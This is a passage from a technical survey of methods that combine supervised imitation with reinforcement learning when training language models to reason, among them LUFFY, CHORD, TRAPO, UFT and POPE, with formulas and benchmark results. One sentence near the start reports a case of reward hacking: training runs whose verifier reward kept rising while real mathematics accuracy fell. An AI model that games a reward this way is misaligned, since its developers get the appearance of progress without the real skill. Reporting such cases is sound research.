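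Many recent recipes, including DAPO, drop the penalty, and Chang and colleagues set it to zero for nearly all of their training on mathematics and code. The penalty is less necessary because a program that checks answers is harder to exploit than a learned reward model, and clipping already limits each update. Dropping it also saves running a reference model on every rollout. Verifiers aren't foolproof, however. Yu and colleagues observed runs in which the training reward kept rising while accuracy on mathematics tests fell.

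The KL penalty doesn't guarantee stability either. In Xu and Wang's calculator experiments, GRPO with the penalty collapsed after about 30 steps, while DAPO without it gave the best pass@1. They attribute the collapse to how GRPO handled groups of answers with nearly equal rewards. DAPO filters out groups in which all answers are right or all are wrong.

### Averaging logits instead

Gan and Zhu (2026), in *LAPO*, keep the fine-tuned model's influence without a penalty. They run two models side by side, a trainable one and a frozen one that has gone through SFT, and average their logits at every token:

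$$z_{\text{mix}} = (1-\alpha)\, z_\theta + \alpha\, z_{\text{SFT}}$$

The pair samples its rollouts from the softmax of $z_{\text{mix}}$, and GRPO then updates only the trainable model. With $\alpha = 0.5$, each token's probability is proportional to the square root of the product of the two models' probabilities, so a token needs some support from both. If there are two candidate tokens, and the trainable model gives one of them 0.9 while the frozen model gives it 0.0001, the pair chooses that token only about 3% of the time. The frozen model thus blocks most malformed text. But no penalty limits the trainable model's changes, and it can raise the pair's probability for that token to one half by raising its own to 0.9999.

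The two models had complementary strengths. On the MATH benchmark with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, the frozen model used the right format 91% of the time but solved only 39.5% of the problems. The trained model alone used the right format 63% of the time and solved 53%. Together they reached 92% and 67.5%. Gan and Zhu report that LAPO beat GRPO with a KL penalty by 7–15% on MATH and by 2–5% on two other tests. It also beat GRPO without a penalty in the one comparison they ran.

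Some of the benefit comes from using two models. On a set of Chinese school mathematics problems, the original 1.5B model solved 0.0% because it never used the required format, and the fine-tuned model solved 39.8%. Averaging their logits gave 55.6% before any reinforcement learning. The reported gains likewise come from comparing a pair of models with a single GRPO model, and the pair takes more computation and memory to run. Gan and Zhu suggest training one model to imitate the pair, which would remove the extra computation and memory, though the gains might not carry over. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, the trained model alone did better than the equally weighted pair at all three model sizes.

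## Imitation and reward in one training objective

In SFT-then-RL, the demonstrations affect the second stage only through the fine-tuned model they produced. Mixed-policy training instead uses a single stage that blends or alternates updates from demonstrations with updates from the model's own rewarded rollouts. Researchers tried this on small translation and summarization networks about ten years before they applied it to reasoning models.

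### MIXER

Ranzato and colleagues designed MIXER so that the model never has to search through whole sentences from a poor start. Training begins with 20 to 25 passes over the data using imitation alone, with the SFT loss (also called cross-entropy). The model then receives each reference sentence without its last two or three words and writes the ending. The SFT loss trains the given words, and REINFORCE trains the ending, with a score for the finished sentence as the reward. After every five passes, REINFORCE is extended to another two or three words, until it covers the whole sentence. For headlines of up to 15 words, this takes about eight rounds.

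At the perplexity of 50 mentioned earlier, a two-word ending has only about 2,500 plausible versions. By the time the model has to write four words, it has already practised the last two.

These are the test scores, which measure how many short word sequences an output shares with a human reference (ROUGE for summarization, BLEU for the other two tasks):

| | Cross-entropy | Data as Demonstrator | MIXER |
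|---|---|---|---|
| Summarization | 13.01 | 12.18 | 16.22 |
| Translation | 17.74 | 20.12 | 20.73 |
| Image captioning | 27.8 | 28.16 | 29.16 |

Data as Demonstrator, an earlier method, sometimes feeds the model its own previous word during training but still uses the reference's next word as the target. This addresses exposure bias without a reward. In translation, it improved the score by 2.4 points, compared with 3.0 for MIXER, so most of MIXER's gain may have come from training on the model's own text. In summarization, it did worse than plain imitation, and only MIXER improved the score.

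From a random start, REINFORCE alone never converged, and adding cross-entropy without the gradual schedule did not get training started either. Training for one metric could also lower another. A summarization model trained for ROUGE scored 5.80 on BLEU, below the 8.16 of a model trained only by imitation, while one trained for BLEU scored 9.32.

Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2016), in *Improved Image Captioning via Policy Gradient optimization of SPIDEr*, found MIXER's gradual schedule hard to tune when they tried it with other rewards. They kept the imitation stage but dropped the mixing. To estimate each word's credit, they sampled several ways of finishing the caption from that word and averaged the scores. Training became faster and more stable. The gradual schedule may have partly made up for crude credit assignment, but the model still needed imitation at the start.

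### Weighted losses in translation and summarization

A simpler way to mix the two methods is to add their objectives together. In *Google's Neural Machine Translation System* (2016), Google trained a model by imitation until it stopped improving, then refined it by maximising the expected reward plus 0.017 times the log-probability of the reference translation. For each sentence, Google sampled 15 translations from the model and subtracted their average reward from each translation's reward, much as GRPO does now. The weight is small partly because a sentence's log-probability can have a magnitude in the tens, while the reward was at most 1.

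The refinement raised the BLEU score for English to French from 38.95 to 39.92 but lowered the score for English to German from 24.67 to 24.60. Human raters saw no benefit in the French translations, which they scored on a scale from 0 to 6. The average was 4.46 before the refinement and 4.44 after it. The comparison used only 500 sentences, so it could have missed a small improvement, but Google left reward training out of its experiments on production data.

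The size of the French gain also depended on how the model generated its translations. On the development set, reward training added 1.7 points when the program searched only for the most probable translation, but 0.8 when the search also corrected for length and untranslated words. Correcting the search could therefore provide part of the same improvement without reward training.

Paulus, Xiong and Socher (2017) used a similar sum for summarizing news articles, weighting the reward loss at 0.9984 and the imitation loss at 0.0016. Training on reward alone gave the highest ROUGE scores, but human judges found those summaries the least readable. The judges preferred summaries from the mixed loss to those from either loss alone. Here the imitation term preserved qualities that the reward did not measure.

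In 2019, Choshen and colleagues questioned whether the reward caused such gains in translation. They argued that reinforcement learning helped mainly where the pretrained model was already close to the right translation. They also suspected that scores rose because training concentrated the model's probability on words it already favoured. In their experiments, a constant reward, which does not depend on translation quality, helped about as much as a real one.

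Kiegeland and Kreutzer replied in 2021 with tests in a wider range of settings, including adapting a model to a new kind of text. They found that exploration and reward scaling mattered a great deal, and that a more concentrated distribution did not explain the gains. Both groups started from models already trained by imitation, and neither claimed that rewards could replace it. They disagreed about how much rewards add to imitation.

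### The general form

Most of these methods minimise some version of

$$L(\theta) = L_{\text{RL}}(\theta) + w\,L_{\text{SFT}}(\theta)$$

where $L_{\text{RL}}$ is the negative of the reward objective and $w$ sets the strength of imitation. If $w$ starts out very large and then drops to zero, the result is SFT-then-RL. The methods of 2025 and 2026 differ in where the demonstration enters this formula and in what determines its weight.

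### LUFFY: the demonstration as an extra rollout

Yan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason under Off-Policy Guidance*, put demonstrations directly into the reward loss. Their method, LUFFY, trains on 45,000 mathematics problems, each with a verified solution by DeepSeek-R1. For each problem, the model generates seven rollouts, and the DeepSeek-R1 solution is added as the eighth. LUFFY computes GRPO's advantages over all eight, but without dividing by the standard deviation.

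Suppose all seven rollouts fail. Ordinary GRPO would learn nothing from them. With the demonstration's reward of 1, the group's average is 1/8, so the demonstration gets an advantage of 0.875 and each failure gets −0.125. If $s$ of the seven rollouts succeed, the demonstration's advantage is $(7-s)/8$:

| Correct rollouts | Demonstration | Each correct rollout | Each wrong rollout |
|---|---|---|---|
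| 0 of 7 | 0.875 | | −0.125 |
| 3 of 7 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| 6 of 7 | 0.125 | 0.125 | −0.875 |
| 7 of 7 | 0 | 0 | |

Imitation therefore fades as the model learns to solve a problem, without a separate schedule. *Online Self-Weighted Fine-Tuning* uses nearly the same weight, the estimated failure rate, but it uses the model's rollouts only to set that weight, not as training data. It samples two rollouts per problem, so if the model solves a problem half the time, both rollouts succeed in a quarter of the steps and the demonstration gets no weight.

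### Importance weights and rare tokens

The demonstration comes from another policy, which raises the question of how to correct for that. The textbook correction is importance sampling. If a teacher with policy $\pi_\phi$ writes the outputs, weighting each by $\pi_\theta/\pi_\phi$ recovers the ordinary reinforcement learning gradient on average:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\phi}\!\left[\frac{\pi_\theta(y)}{\pi_\phi(y)}\, r(y)\, \nabla \log \pi_\theta(y)\right] = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\!\left[\,r(y)\, \nabla \log \pi_\theta(y)\right]$$

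This holds when the teacher can produce every output that the model can. But a fully corrected update would teach the model little on problems it almost never solves, because the corrected gradient has the same average as the ordinary one, which is close to zero on those problems. To learn more from demonstrations than from its own attempts, the model needs an update that departs from this formula.

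LUFFY differs from it by weighting each token separately instead of the whole output, and by setting the teacher's probability to 1. The second change avoids computing the teacher's probabilities, which is awkward when the two models tokenize text differently. The weight on a demonstration token is then $\pi_\theta$, the model's own probability for it. Since $\pi_\theta \nabla \log \pi_\theta = \nabla \pi_\theta$, LUFFY in this form raises the sum of the token probabilities, whereas SFT raises the sum of their logarithms.

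For a token with probability $p$, SFT raises the logit in proportion to $1-p$, while the weighted update, like DFT's, raises it in proportion to $p(1-p)$. At $p = 0.001$ the weighted update is a thousand times weaker than SFT's, so it mostly strengthens tokens that were already fairly likely. Yan and colleagues observed that entropy collapsed faster than in ordinary reinforcement learning. Scores rose quickly at first, then levelled off.

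Even this weak update is far stronger than what the model could get from sampling. If a demonstration has 20 decisive tokens, each with a probability of 0.1, the model would sample all 20 on average once in $10^{20}$ attempts, but each token still gets a tenth of the SFT update. The factor $p(1-p)$ resembles the vanishing gradient described earlier, but here $p$ is the probability of one token rather than of a whole successful output.

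To strengthen the update for rare tokens, LUFFY replaces the weight $\pi$ by the shaped weight

$$f(\pi) = \frac{\pi}{\pi + \lambda}, \qquad f'(\pi) = \frac{\lambda}{(\pi+\lambda)^2}$$

with $\lambda = 0.1$. The derivative $f'$ multiplies the gradient. It is close to 10 for very rare tokens, 2.5 at a probability of 0.1 and only 0.28 at 0.5. Tokens below a probability of about 0.22 gain from shaping, and more probable ones lose.

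The Countdown example from the first section shows the combined effect. After the opening bracket, the model gives 3, 5, 7 and 13 probabilities of 0.6, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.1. Suppose all seven rollouts chose 3 and failed, while the demonstration continues with 5. The logits then move in proportion to these numbers:

| | 3 | 5 | 7 | 13 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seven failures only | −0.35 | +0.09 | +0.18 | +0.09 |
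| With demonstration, no shaping | −0.40 | +0.17 | +0.16 | +0.08 |
| With demonstration and shaping | −0.48 | +0.28 | +0.13 | +0.07 |
| With demonstration at full SFT strength | −0.88 | +0.88 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Without shaping, the wrong token 7 gains almost as much as the demonstrated token 5, because the penalties on token 3 favour token 7. With shaping, token 5 gains about twice as much as token 7. The full SFT update is much stronger than either.

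In tests on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, adding demonstrations without shaping gave an average of 44.4% over six mathematics benchmarks, slightly below the 45.5% from ordinary reinforcement learning. Shaping raised the average to 47.8%. Then removing the clipping from the model's own rollouts raised it to 50.1%, because LUFFY changes the policy quickly and the clipping had suppressed many updates. Neither change helped in training without demonstrations. Results were noticeably worse when $\lambda$ was above or below 0.1.

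Yan and colleagues also prove that training with importance weights converges to a point where the gradient is zero, though this doesn't guarantee a high reward. The proof requires the weights to stay within fixed limits, and its bound grows with the square root of the ratio of the largest weight to the smallest. When the weights are the model's own token probabilities, which can be one in a million, that square root can reach 1,000.

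### LUFFY on problems that were too hard

The case for adding demonstrations is clearest when a model cannot learn from its own attempts. Yan and colleagues tested this with Llama-3.1-8B, a 2024 model. They sorted the training problems by how many tokens DeepSeek-R1 used to solve them. The easy set had about 7,300 problems with solutions of up to 2,000 tokens, and the hard set had about 25,400 with solutions of up to 4,000.

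Ordinary reinforcement learning worked on the easy set, but on the hard set its training reward collapsed to zero. LUFFY's reward rose steadily on both. Yan and colleagues attribute the collapse to a shortage of successful rollouts, which fits the theory of coverage. However, the hard set includes the easy set's short-solution problems, so some of its problems were within the model's reach. Scarce successes alone do not explain why the reward fell to zero, and interference between easy and hard problems may have contributed.

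Learning on the hard set did not make Llama a strong reasoner. In the main comparison, which used the easy set, Llama averaged 13.2% over the six benchmarks with LUFFY and 9.6% with ordinary reinforcement learning. Meta's instruction-tuned version of the model scored 17.1%.

### CHORD and SRFT: the demonstration as a second loss

Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy RL Meets Off-Policy Experts*, keep the two losses separate. Their method, CHORD, minimises

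$$L(\theta) = (1-\mu)\,L_{\text{GRPO}}(\theta) + \mu\,L_{\text{SFT}}(\theta)$$

In one version, $\mu$ falls from 0.9 to 0.05 during the first 200 steps and then stays there. The ratio of the imitation loss's weight to the reward loss's weight drops from 9 to about 0.05.

CHORD can use demonstrations of problems outside the current batch, so it is usable when demonstrations are scarce. In the mathematics experiments, 5,000 problems came with demonstrations and a separate 20,000 were used for reinforcement learning. However, when all eight rollouts for a problem fail, their rewards still provide no gradient. Any later success on that problem has to come from skills the model learned from demonstrations of other problems. LUFFY needs a solution to every training problem, but it can learn from each solution directly.

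The other version of CHORD keeps $\mu$ fixed, for instance at 0.1, and multiplies the SFT loss for each token by $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability the model gives the demonstrated token. This weight is largest at $p = 0.5$ and approaches zero as $p$ approaches 0 or 1.

SRFT (Fu et al., 2025) combines both designs by mixing demonstrations into the group of rollouts and adding an SFT loss. Its loss weights depend on the model's entropy, a measure of uncertainty, whereas LUFFY's weight depends on how often the model succeeds.

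### HPT and ReLIFT: switching between the methods

Other designs choose one method at a time. *Towards a Unified View of Large Language Model Post-Training* introduced HPT, which uses only the reward loss if the model's rollouts for a problem do well enough, and otherwise uses only SFT on the demonstration. At the strictest setting, HPT uses SFT only when all rollouts fail.

This applies imitation where rewards carry no information, but the switch is abrupt. A model that solves a problem 10% of the time fails all eight rollouts 43% of the time, so whether it gets a full SFT update or none depends largely on chance. LUFFY's weight on the demonstration changes more gradually, with the demonstration's advantage falling only from 0.875 to 0.75 after a first success.

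ReLIFT, from *Learning What Reinforcement Learning Can't* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2025), alternates between reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning (SFT) over longer periods. During reinforcement learning, it collects problems on which the model does poorly. It later fine-tunes the model on demonstrations for those problems and returns to reinforcement learning. Developers therefore need demonstrations only for those problems, but the model may have changed by the time it is fine-tuned on them.

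SASR, another method from 2025, chooses at random between an SFT step and a reinforcement learning step, with SFT more likely when the model's outputs are unlike the demonstrations. This can lead to unnecessary imitation when the model solves a problem correctly but in its own way.

### When the two gradients conflict

Imitation and reward agree when the model needs exactly what the demonstration contains. They conflict when the demonstration's way of answering does not suit the model. Suppose a model can solve a problem in its usual short style, which succeeds 50% of the time, or in the teacher's long style, which it handles less well and which succeeds 40% of the time. All demonstrations are in the long style. If $v$ is the probability of choosing that style, the mixed objective with a fixed $\mu$ maximises

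$$(1-\mu)(0.5 - 0.1v) + \mu \log v$$

The maximum is at $v = \mu/(0.1(1-\mu))$, or at 1 if that number is larger. The model ends up using the long style 20% of the time with $\mu = 0.02$ and 53% of the time with $\mu = 0.05$. From about $\mu = 0.09$ upwards, it always uses the long style, even though that style works less well. The model returns fully to the better style only if the weight goes to zero.

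Experiments by Zhang and colleagues with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct are consistent with this. Fixed imitation weights of 0.5 and 0.1 hurt performance, and 0.02 was not significantly better than reinforcement learning alone. Lowering the weight during training worked better than all three fixed values, but reward still dropped early on, as the model lost its old response patterns before it had fully learned the new ones.

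Zhang and colleagues saw the same pattern with SFT alone, where accuracy dropped, then rose above its original level, then declined slightly as the model overfitted. They also tried basing the weight on the model's success, using a threshold minus the average reward. This worked but needed a lot of tuning.

### Copying the teacher's style

A mixed loss can also make the model adopt the teacher's length and phrasing, whether or not they help. The average lengths of outputs in Zhang and colleagues' experiments show how far this went:

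| | Mathematics, tokens | Tool use, tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations by DeepSeek-R1 | 6,132 | 315 |
| Original model | 659 | 147 |
| Reinforcement learning alone | 1,423 | 118 |
| CHORD with falling $\mu$ | 6,081 | 197 |
| CHORD with token weights | 2,444 | 120 |

As $\mu$ fell, the model's mathematical solutions became almost exactly as long as the teacher's. The token weights $p(1-p)$ largely prevented this. For example, the model being trained would almost never produce a typical DeepSeek-R1 opening such as "Okay", so that token gets almost no weight. But an unfamiliar step that the solution needs also gets little weight. Some extra length was useful in mathematics, while in tool use the model did well with short outputs.

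Yan and colleagues measured imitation by comparing outputs with DeepSeek-R1's on 1,000 new problems. The BLEU similarity was 8.8 for ordinary reinforcement learning, 44.8 for LUFFY and 57.5 for SFT. LUFFY's score is much closer to SFT's than to ordinary reinforcement learning's, although they describe its imitation as selective. BLEU counts shared word sequences, so it cannot separate borrowed reasoning from borrowed phrasing.

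Output length is clearer evidence that LUFFY copies less. Its outputs averaged 2,832 tokens on the benchmarks, compared with 4,646 for SFT, whose incorrect answers were often long and unproductive. In a run that added a plain SFT loss to reinforcement learning, outputs grew longer than the demonstrations. Generating these long rollouts also slowed training, which took 133 hours on eight processors, compared with 77 for LUFFY.

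### Instability and the treatment of rare tokens

Adding an ordinary SFT loss can greatly reduce benchmark scores. In *Trust-Region Adaptive Policy Optimization* (Su, Guan and colleagues, 2025), GRPO averaged 50.4% over five mathematics benchmarks. Letting the model continue from parts of demonstrations raised this to 52.7%, but adding an SFT loss on those parts lowered it to 32.3%. In Yan and colleagues' experiments, a plain SFT loss reduced the average from 45.5% to 40.1%.

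Su and colleagues attribute the damage to the way SFT spreads probability. The SFT loss becomes very large when the model gives a demonstrated token almost no probability, so training pushes the model to cover everything the teacher might write. A model that cannot represent all of it may put probability between the teacher's typical outputs, on text that neither model would normally write. In a toy experiment, a distribution with two peaks was trained to match one with three, and it temporarily put probability in the empty regions between the peaks, most of which disappeared with longer training. In SFT-then-RL, the model has time to recover before it generates any rollouts, whereas in mixed training the next rollouts come from the half-trained model, and any that are repetitive or broken earn no reward.

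TRAPO, the method from Su and colleagues, therefore limits the updates for rare tokens. SFT's gradient can be written as $\nabla p$ multiplied by $1/p$, and TRAPO replaces $1/p$ with $1/\max(p, \alpha)$, where $\alpha = 0.1$. At the logits, $1/p$ cancels against the factor of $p$ in $\nabla p$, so the SFT update never exceeds 1. Su and colleagues describe $1/p$ as a source of exploding gradients, but the problem is better described as many unfamiliar tokens receiving nearly the maximum update at once.

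TRAPO also changes what the model eventually learns. Suppose the teacher assigns four tokens probabilities of 0.6, 0.3, 0.06 and 0.04. Given enough data, SFT would reproduce all four probabilities. TRAPO's optimum drops the last two tokens and rescales the others to 0.67 and 0.33. This makes the model's output less varied than the teacher's but reduces the risk of strange continuations.

The following numbers, calculated from the methods' formulas, show how strongly each one raises the logit of a demonstrated token, before any advantage or overall weight:

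| Model's probability for the token | 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 0.999 | 0.990 | 0.900 | 0.500 | 0.100 |
| LUFFY without shaping | 0.001 | 0.010 | 0.090 | 0.250 | 0.090 |
| LUFFY with shaping | 0.010 | 0.082 | 0.225 | 0.069 | 0.009 |
| CHORD with token weights | 0.001 | 0.010 | 0.081 | 0.125 | 0.009 |
| TRAPO | 0.010 | 0.099 | 0.900 | 0.500 | 0.100 |

LUFFY, TRAPO and CHORD all give a token with probability 0.001 at most a hundredth of the update that SFT gives it. CHORD gives such unlikely tokens the smallest update of the three. TRAPO's update is identical to SFT's for tokens with a probability of 0.1 or higher. LUFFY's shaping puts more emphasis on rare tokens than LUFFY without shaping does, but not more than SFT.

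RL-PLUS, from Dong, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *RL-PLUS*, takes the opposite approach and emphasises rare tokens. It replaces the importance weight with

$$\frac{2\,\pi_\theta}{\pi_\omega + \pi_{\text{old}}}$$

where $\pi_\omega$ is the policy that wrote the demonstrations and $\pi_{\text{old}}$ is the model before the current updates. Since $\pi_\omega$ is usually unknown, Dong and colleagues estimate it as an equal mixture of $\pi_{\text{old}}$ and a uniform distribution. The ratio stays moderate because the denominator always contains the model's own recent probability.

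If the uniform distribution covers 100,000 tokens, the ratio starts at about 1.33 whether a token's probability is 0.1 or 0.001, so it hardly reduces the update for rare tokens. RL-PLUS also multiplies the advantage of a demonstrated token with probability $p$ by $(1-p)^\gamma$, which lowers the advantage for tokens the model already expects. The resulting update resembles SFT with less weight on those tokens.

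Dong and colleagues argue that new knowledge is found in correct but improbable tokens, while Su and colleagues see improbable tokens as the main source of instability. Both could be right, depending on how different the teacher is from the model and how many such tokens a demonstration contains. Each group reported higher scores than LUFFY, so the benchmarks do not settle which treatment of these tokens is better. Dong and colleagues also list a run with a plain SFT loss as evidence that imitation and reward are difficult to mix. Its scores on all six benchmarks are identical to those in Yan and colleagues' paper, so it should not count as a second confirmation.

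### Setting the weight automatically

A fixed weight can be wrong in different ways as training proceeds, and a schedule has to guess in advance when the model will be ready for less imitation. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *GAC*, instead calculate the weight from how noisy the two gradients are. Let $\sigma_s^2$ and $\sigma_r^2$ be the variances of the SFT and reinforcement learning gradients, and $\Delta^2$ the squared distance between their true values. The developer chooses a target share $\alpha$ for imitation. If the noise in the two gradients is independent, a mixture with weight $\mu$ on SFT has an expected squared error of

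$$(\mu-\alpha)^2\Delta^2 + \mu^2\sigma_s^2 + (1-\mu)^2\sigma_r^2$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives the best weight:

$$\mu^* = \frac{\alpha\,\Delta^2 + \sigma_r^2}{\Delta^2+\sigma_s^2+\sigma_r^2}$$

With a target of $\alpha = 0.2$ and both $\Delta^2$ and $\sigma_s^2$ equal to 1, the weight on imitation is 0.55 when the reward gradient is noisy ($\sigma_r^2 = 2$) and 0.28 when that noise falls to 0.5. When the two gradients disagree strongly, the noise matters little and the weight returns to about 0.2. The formula therefore helps with noise, but when imitation and reward conflict, the weight stays close to the target the developer chose.

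Measuring these quantities exactly at every step would take a lot of computation, so GAC estimates $\sigma_r^2$ from the spread of the advantages and $\sigma_s^2$ from the spread of the SFT losses, which training already produces. The estimates had correlations of 0.82 and 0.76 with the true values. GAC then averages the weight over time, blends it with a preset schedule and limits each change to 0.01.

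With these safeguards but without CHORD's token weights, GAC scored 65.8% on AMC, a mathematics competition, compared with 62.8% for the best controller based on a simple rule. Hu and colleagues averaged three training runs per method and advise caution about the statistical tests. They also found far fewer large jumps in the weight.

On very hard problems, the estimate for $\sigma_r^2$ by itself lowers the weight on imitation just when the model has the least to learn from its own attempts. GRPO's advantages have a variance of 1 in a group with both successes and failures, but they are all zero when every rollout fails. As more groups fail completely, the overall variance of the advantages shrinks, and GAC therefore treats the reward gradient as more reliable. The preset schedule limits this effect, and LUFFY and HPT avoid it by responding to the success rate on each problem.

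## Starting attempts partway through a known solution

A demonstration can also serve as a starting point instead of a text to imitate. In prefix guidance, the trainer gives the model the first part of a correct solution, the model writes the rest, and a verifier scores the result as usual. MIXER did something similar in 2015, when it gave the network all but the last few words of a sentence.

### Working backwards through Countdown

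Take the puzzle of making 24 from 3, 5, 7 and 13, and suppose that only one of its 1,152 paths is correct. If the trainer reveals the step 5 × 13 = 65, the model only has to combine 65, 3 and 7. That leaves 12 options for the next step and four for the last. If the trainer also reveals 65 + 7 = 72, only the four ways of combining 72 and 3 remain. The help has a large effect on how often a group of eight random attempts contains a success:

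| Revealed steps | Remaining paths | Groups with a success |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,152 | 0.7% |
| 5 × 13 = 65 | 48 | 16% |
| 5 × 13 = 65 and 65 + 7 = 72 | 4 | 90% |

A learner can use this to work backwards. With two steps revealed, it needs at most four tries to find that 72 ÷ 3 = 24. The trainer then reveals only the first step. The learner tries the 12 possible second steps, and when it writes 65 + 7 = 72, it reaches a position from which it has already learned to finish. Finally, with nothing revealed, it tries the 24 possible first steps. The three stages take at most 4 + 12 + 24 = 40 tries instead of 1,152.

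With $B$ choices at each of $H$ steps, the learner now needs at most $B \times H$ tries instead of $B^H$, because the numbers of options add up instead of multiplying. For ten choices at each of 20 steps, that is 200 tries instead of $10^{20}$.

The trainer already has the answer to this puzzle and uses it to train a model to make good choices from positions it reaches by itself, including on new puzzles. Prefix guidance therefore works only if what the model learns with help carries over to attempts without help.

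### R3 and the length of the hint

In 2024, Xi and colleagues applied this idea to language models in a method called R3. It uses a reverse curriculum, in which attempts start near the end of a solution at first and move towards the beginning as training continues. The simplest version shortens the hint by a fixed amount at regular intervals. Liu and colleagues point out that typical solutions have no more than ten sentences, so each cut changes the task abruptly and can make training unstable. R3 avoids this by choosing the hint length at random, with all lengths equally likely, throughout training. But most attempts then start with help that the model won't have at test time.

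In experiments by Liu and colleagues, R3 helped a model that could not learn from its own attempts. Llama-3.2-3B reached 17.6% on Countdown with R3, while ordinary reinforcement learning left it at 0.0%. Qwen2.5-3B, which could already earn rewards, did better without hints, averaging 32.2% over all benchmarks after ordinary reinforcement learning and 28.0% after R3.

### UFT: fading hints and a term for imitation

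Liu and colleagues designed Unified Fine-Tuning (UFT) to make the hints disappear gradually. At each training step, a number $p$ sets the average share of the solution to reveal. For a solution of $L$ sentences, UFT draws the hint length from a binomial distribution, as if it tossed $L$ coins that each land heads with probability $p$ and revealed as many sentences as there were heads. These are the resulting probabilities for a Countdown solution with three steps:

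| $p$ | No hint | One step | Two steps | All three steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.0% | 0.7% | 13.5% | 85.7% |
| 0.50 | 12.5% | 37.5% | 37.5% | 12.5% |
| 0.05 | 85.7% | 13.5% | 0.7% | 0.0% |

During the first 300 of 500 training steps, $p$ falls from 0.95 to 0.05 along a cosine curve, slowly at both ends and fastest in the middle. The last 200 steps use no hints, so the model finishes training under test conditions. In the experiments, hints had at most five sentences.

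Fading hints alone worked better than R3 but worse than SFT-then-RL, and for Llama-3.2-1B they worked worse than SFT alone. Liu and colleagues attribute this to missing knowledge. A hint makes success more likely, but the model still learns only from a score at the end. UFT therefore adds an imitation term for the hint:

$$J_{\text{UFT}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\,J_{\text{RL}}(\text{continuation}) + \beta \sum_{h=1}^{l} \log \pi_\theta(a^*_h \mid x, a^*_{<h})\right]$$

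Here $l$ is the hint length, $a^*_h$ is step $h$ of the known solution, and $J_{\text{RL}}$ contains the reward and the usual KL penalty. The weight $\beta$ was 0.001. As $p$ falls, UFT moves from pure imitation, when the hint covers the whole solution, to ordinary reinforcement learning, when there is no hint. With the imitation term, small models did about as well as with SFT-then-RL. When Qwen2.5-0.5B was trained on logic puzzles, it produced correct answers at every training step with UFT but rarely produced any with ordinary reinforcement learning.

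### A polynomial bound

Liu and colleagues also prove that a version of UFT reaches a pass@1 of 50% after trying at most on the order of

$$B\,\frac{H^5(\log B)^2}{\Delta^2}$$

leaves of the search tree. $\Delta$ is the difference in reward between a correct solution and the best incorrect one. It is 0.9 if a correct answer earns 1 and a well-formed wrong one earns 0.1. The number of tries grows with the fifth power of the solution's length, whereas the lower bound of $B^H/4$ for learning from rewards alone grows exponentially.

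The proof measures how far the learner falls short of a policy that always follows the correct path. This shortfall is a sum over the $H$ decision points on that path. The proof uses R3's uniform hint lengths, so each of those points is the starting point of an attempt with probability $1/(H+1)$. Without hints, a random policy would reach a point $h$ steps down the path with probability only $B^{-h}$. Regular practice at every point limits the shortfall after $T$ updates to roughly

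$$\frac{(H+1)^2 \log B}{\sqrt{T}}$$

To bring this below a fixed fraction of $\Delta$, the learner needs on the order of $H^4(\log B)^2/\Delta^2$ updates. Each update tries about $B \times H$ leaves, because the algorithm samples a continuation for every choice at every step of an attempt. Multiplying the number of updates by the number of leaves per update gives the bound.

The exponential lower bound applies to a learner that receives only the rewards of the leaves it tries. UFT's learner also receives part of a correct path, so the result does not contradict the bound. Sometimes the hint covers all $H$ steps, and a program that copied it would need no search. The theorem is therefore about how quickly training with hints leads to success without them.

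The constants in the proof are large. For ten choices at each of 20 steps, starting from a random policy, the full formula gives about $7 \times 10^{12}$ leaves, compared with at least $2.5 \times 10^{19}$ without hints. For a tree as small as the Countdown puzzle's, it gives far more than the 1,152 paths that exist. The proof also assumes a separate set of parameters for every position in the tree, which rules out both interference and transfer between problems.

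### POPE: the shortest useful prefix

Qu and colleagues developed POPE (privileged on-policy exploration) after exploration bonuses and easier problems had failed to help enough. The privileged information is the opening of a human-written solution, which the model uses as a hint but is not trained to imitate.

For each hard problem, they first test several evenly spaced cut-off points in the solution and keep the shortest prefix from which the original model succeeds at least once. A longer prefix would leave the model less to learn and take it further from what it might write by itself. If no prefix leads to a success, they pick a random one shorter than a quarter of the solution. Each problem's prefix stays the same throughout training.

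The prefix goes into the prompt, along with an instruction to study the partial solution, identify the steps already taken and complete the rest. Half of the prompts for hard problems contain this guidance, and the other half contain only the problem. In both cases, GRPO trains the model on its own output. Since the prefix is part of the prompt, GRPO never updates the model towards the human author's words.

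Qu and colleagues compared POPE with ordinary reinforcement learning and with two kinds of SFT. One trained on the full human solutions. The other trained on POPE's prefixes, each followed by a correct completion that the model had written itself. These are the results for Qwen3-4B-Instruct, in per cent:

| Training | Hard problems, pass@1 | Hard problems, pass@16 | AIME 2025, pass@1 | HMMT 2025, pass@1 |
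|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning alone | 13.55 | 32.89 | 49.58 | 31.04 |
| POPE | 15.50 | 42.53 | 53.12 | 37.81 |
| SFT on full human solutions | 2.00 | 12.37 | 33.89 | 24.50 |
| SFT on prefixes with own completions | 5.14 | 24.50 | 38.12 | 30.08 |
| Reinforcement learning, 1,000 easy problems added | 2.24 | 25.12 | 61.88 | 37.03 |
| POPE, 1,000 easy problems added | 13.98 | 36.42 | 62.01 | 40.45 |

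Ordinary reinforcement learning produced most of the improvement in pass@1 on the hard problems, even though the model had almost never solved them before. POPE added only about two more points to pass@1 but almost ten to pass@16, so guidance mainly helped the model solve additional problems at least some of the time.

Guidance made the biggest difference when the training set also included easy problems. With that mix, ordinary training reached a pass@1 of 2.24% on the hard problems, compared with 13.98% for POPE. Guided attempts earned rewards early, so the easy problems no longer supplied nearly all of the gradient. In the experiment with one easy and one hard problem, guidance was the only addition that clearly sped up learning on the hard one.

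The hard problems in the table are the training problems, so some of the gains could come from memorised answers. Memorisation would not explain the higher scores on HMMT, whose problems were not in the training set. POPE beat ordinary reinforcement learning on HMMT by 6.8 points without the easy problems and by 3.4 points with them.

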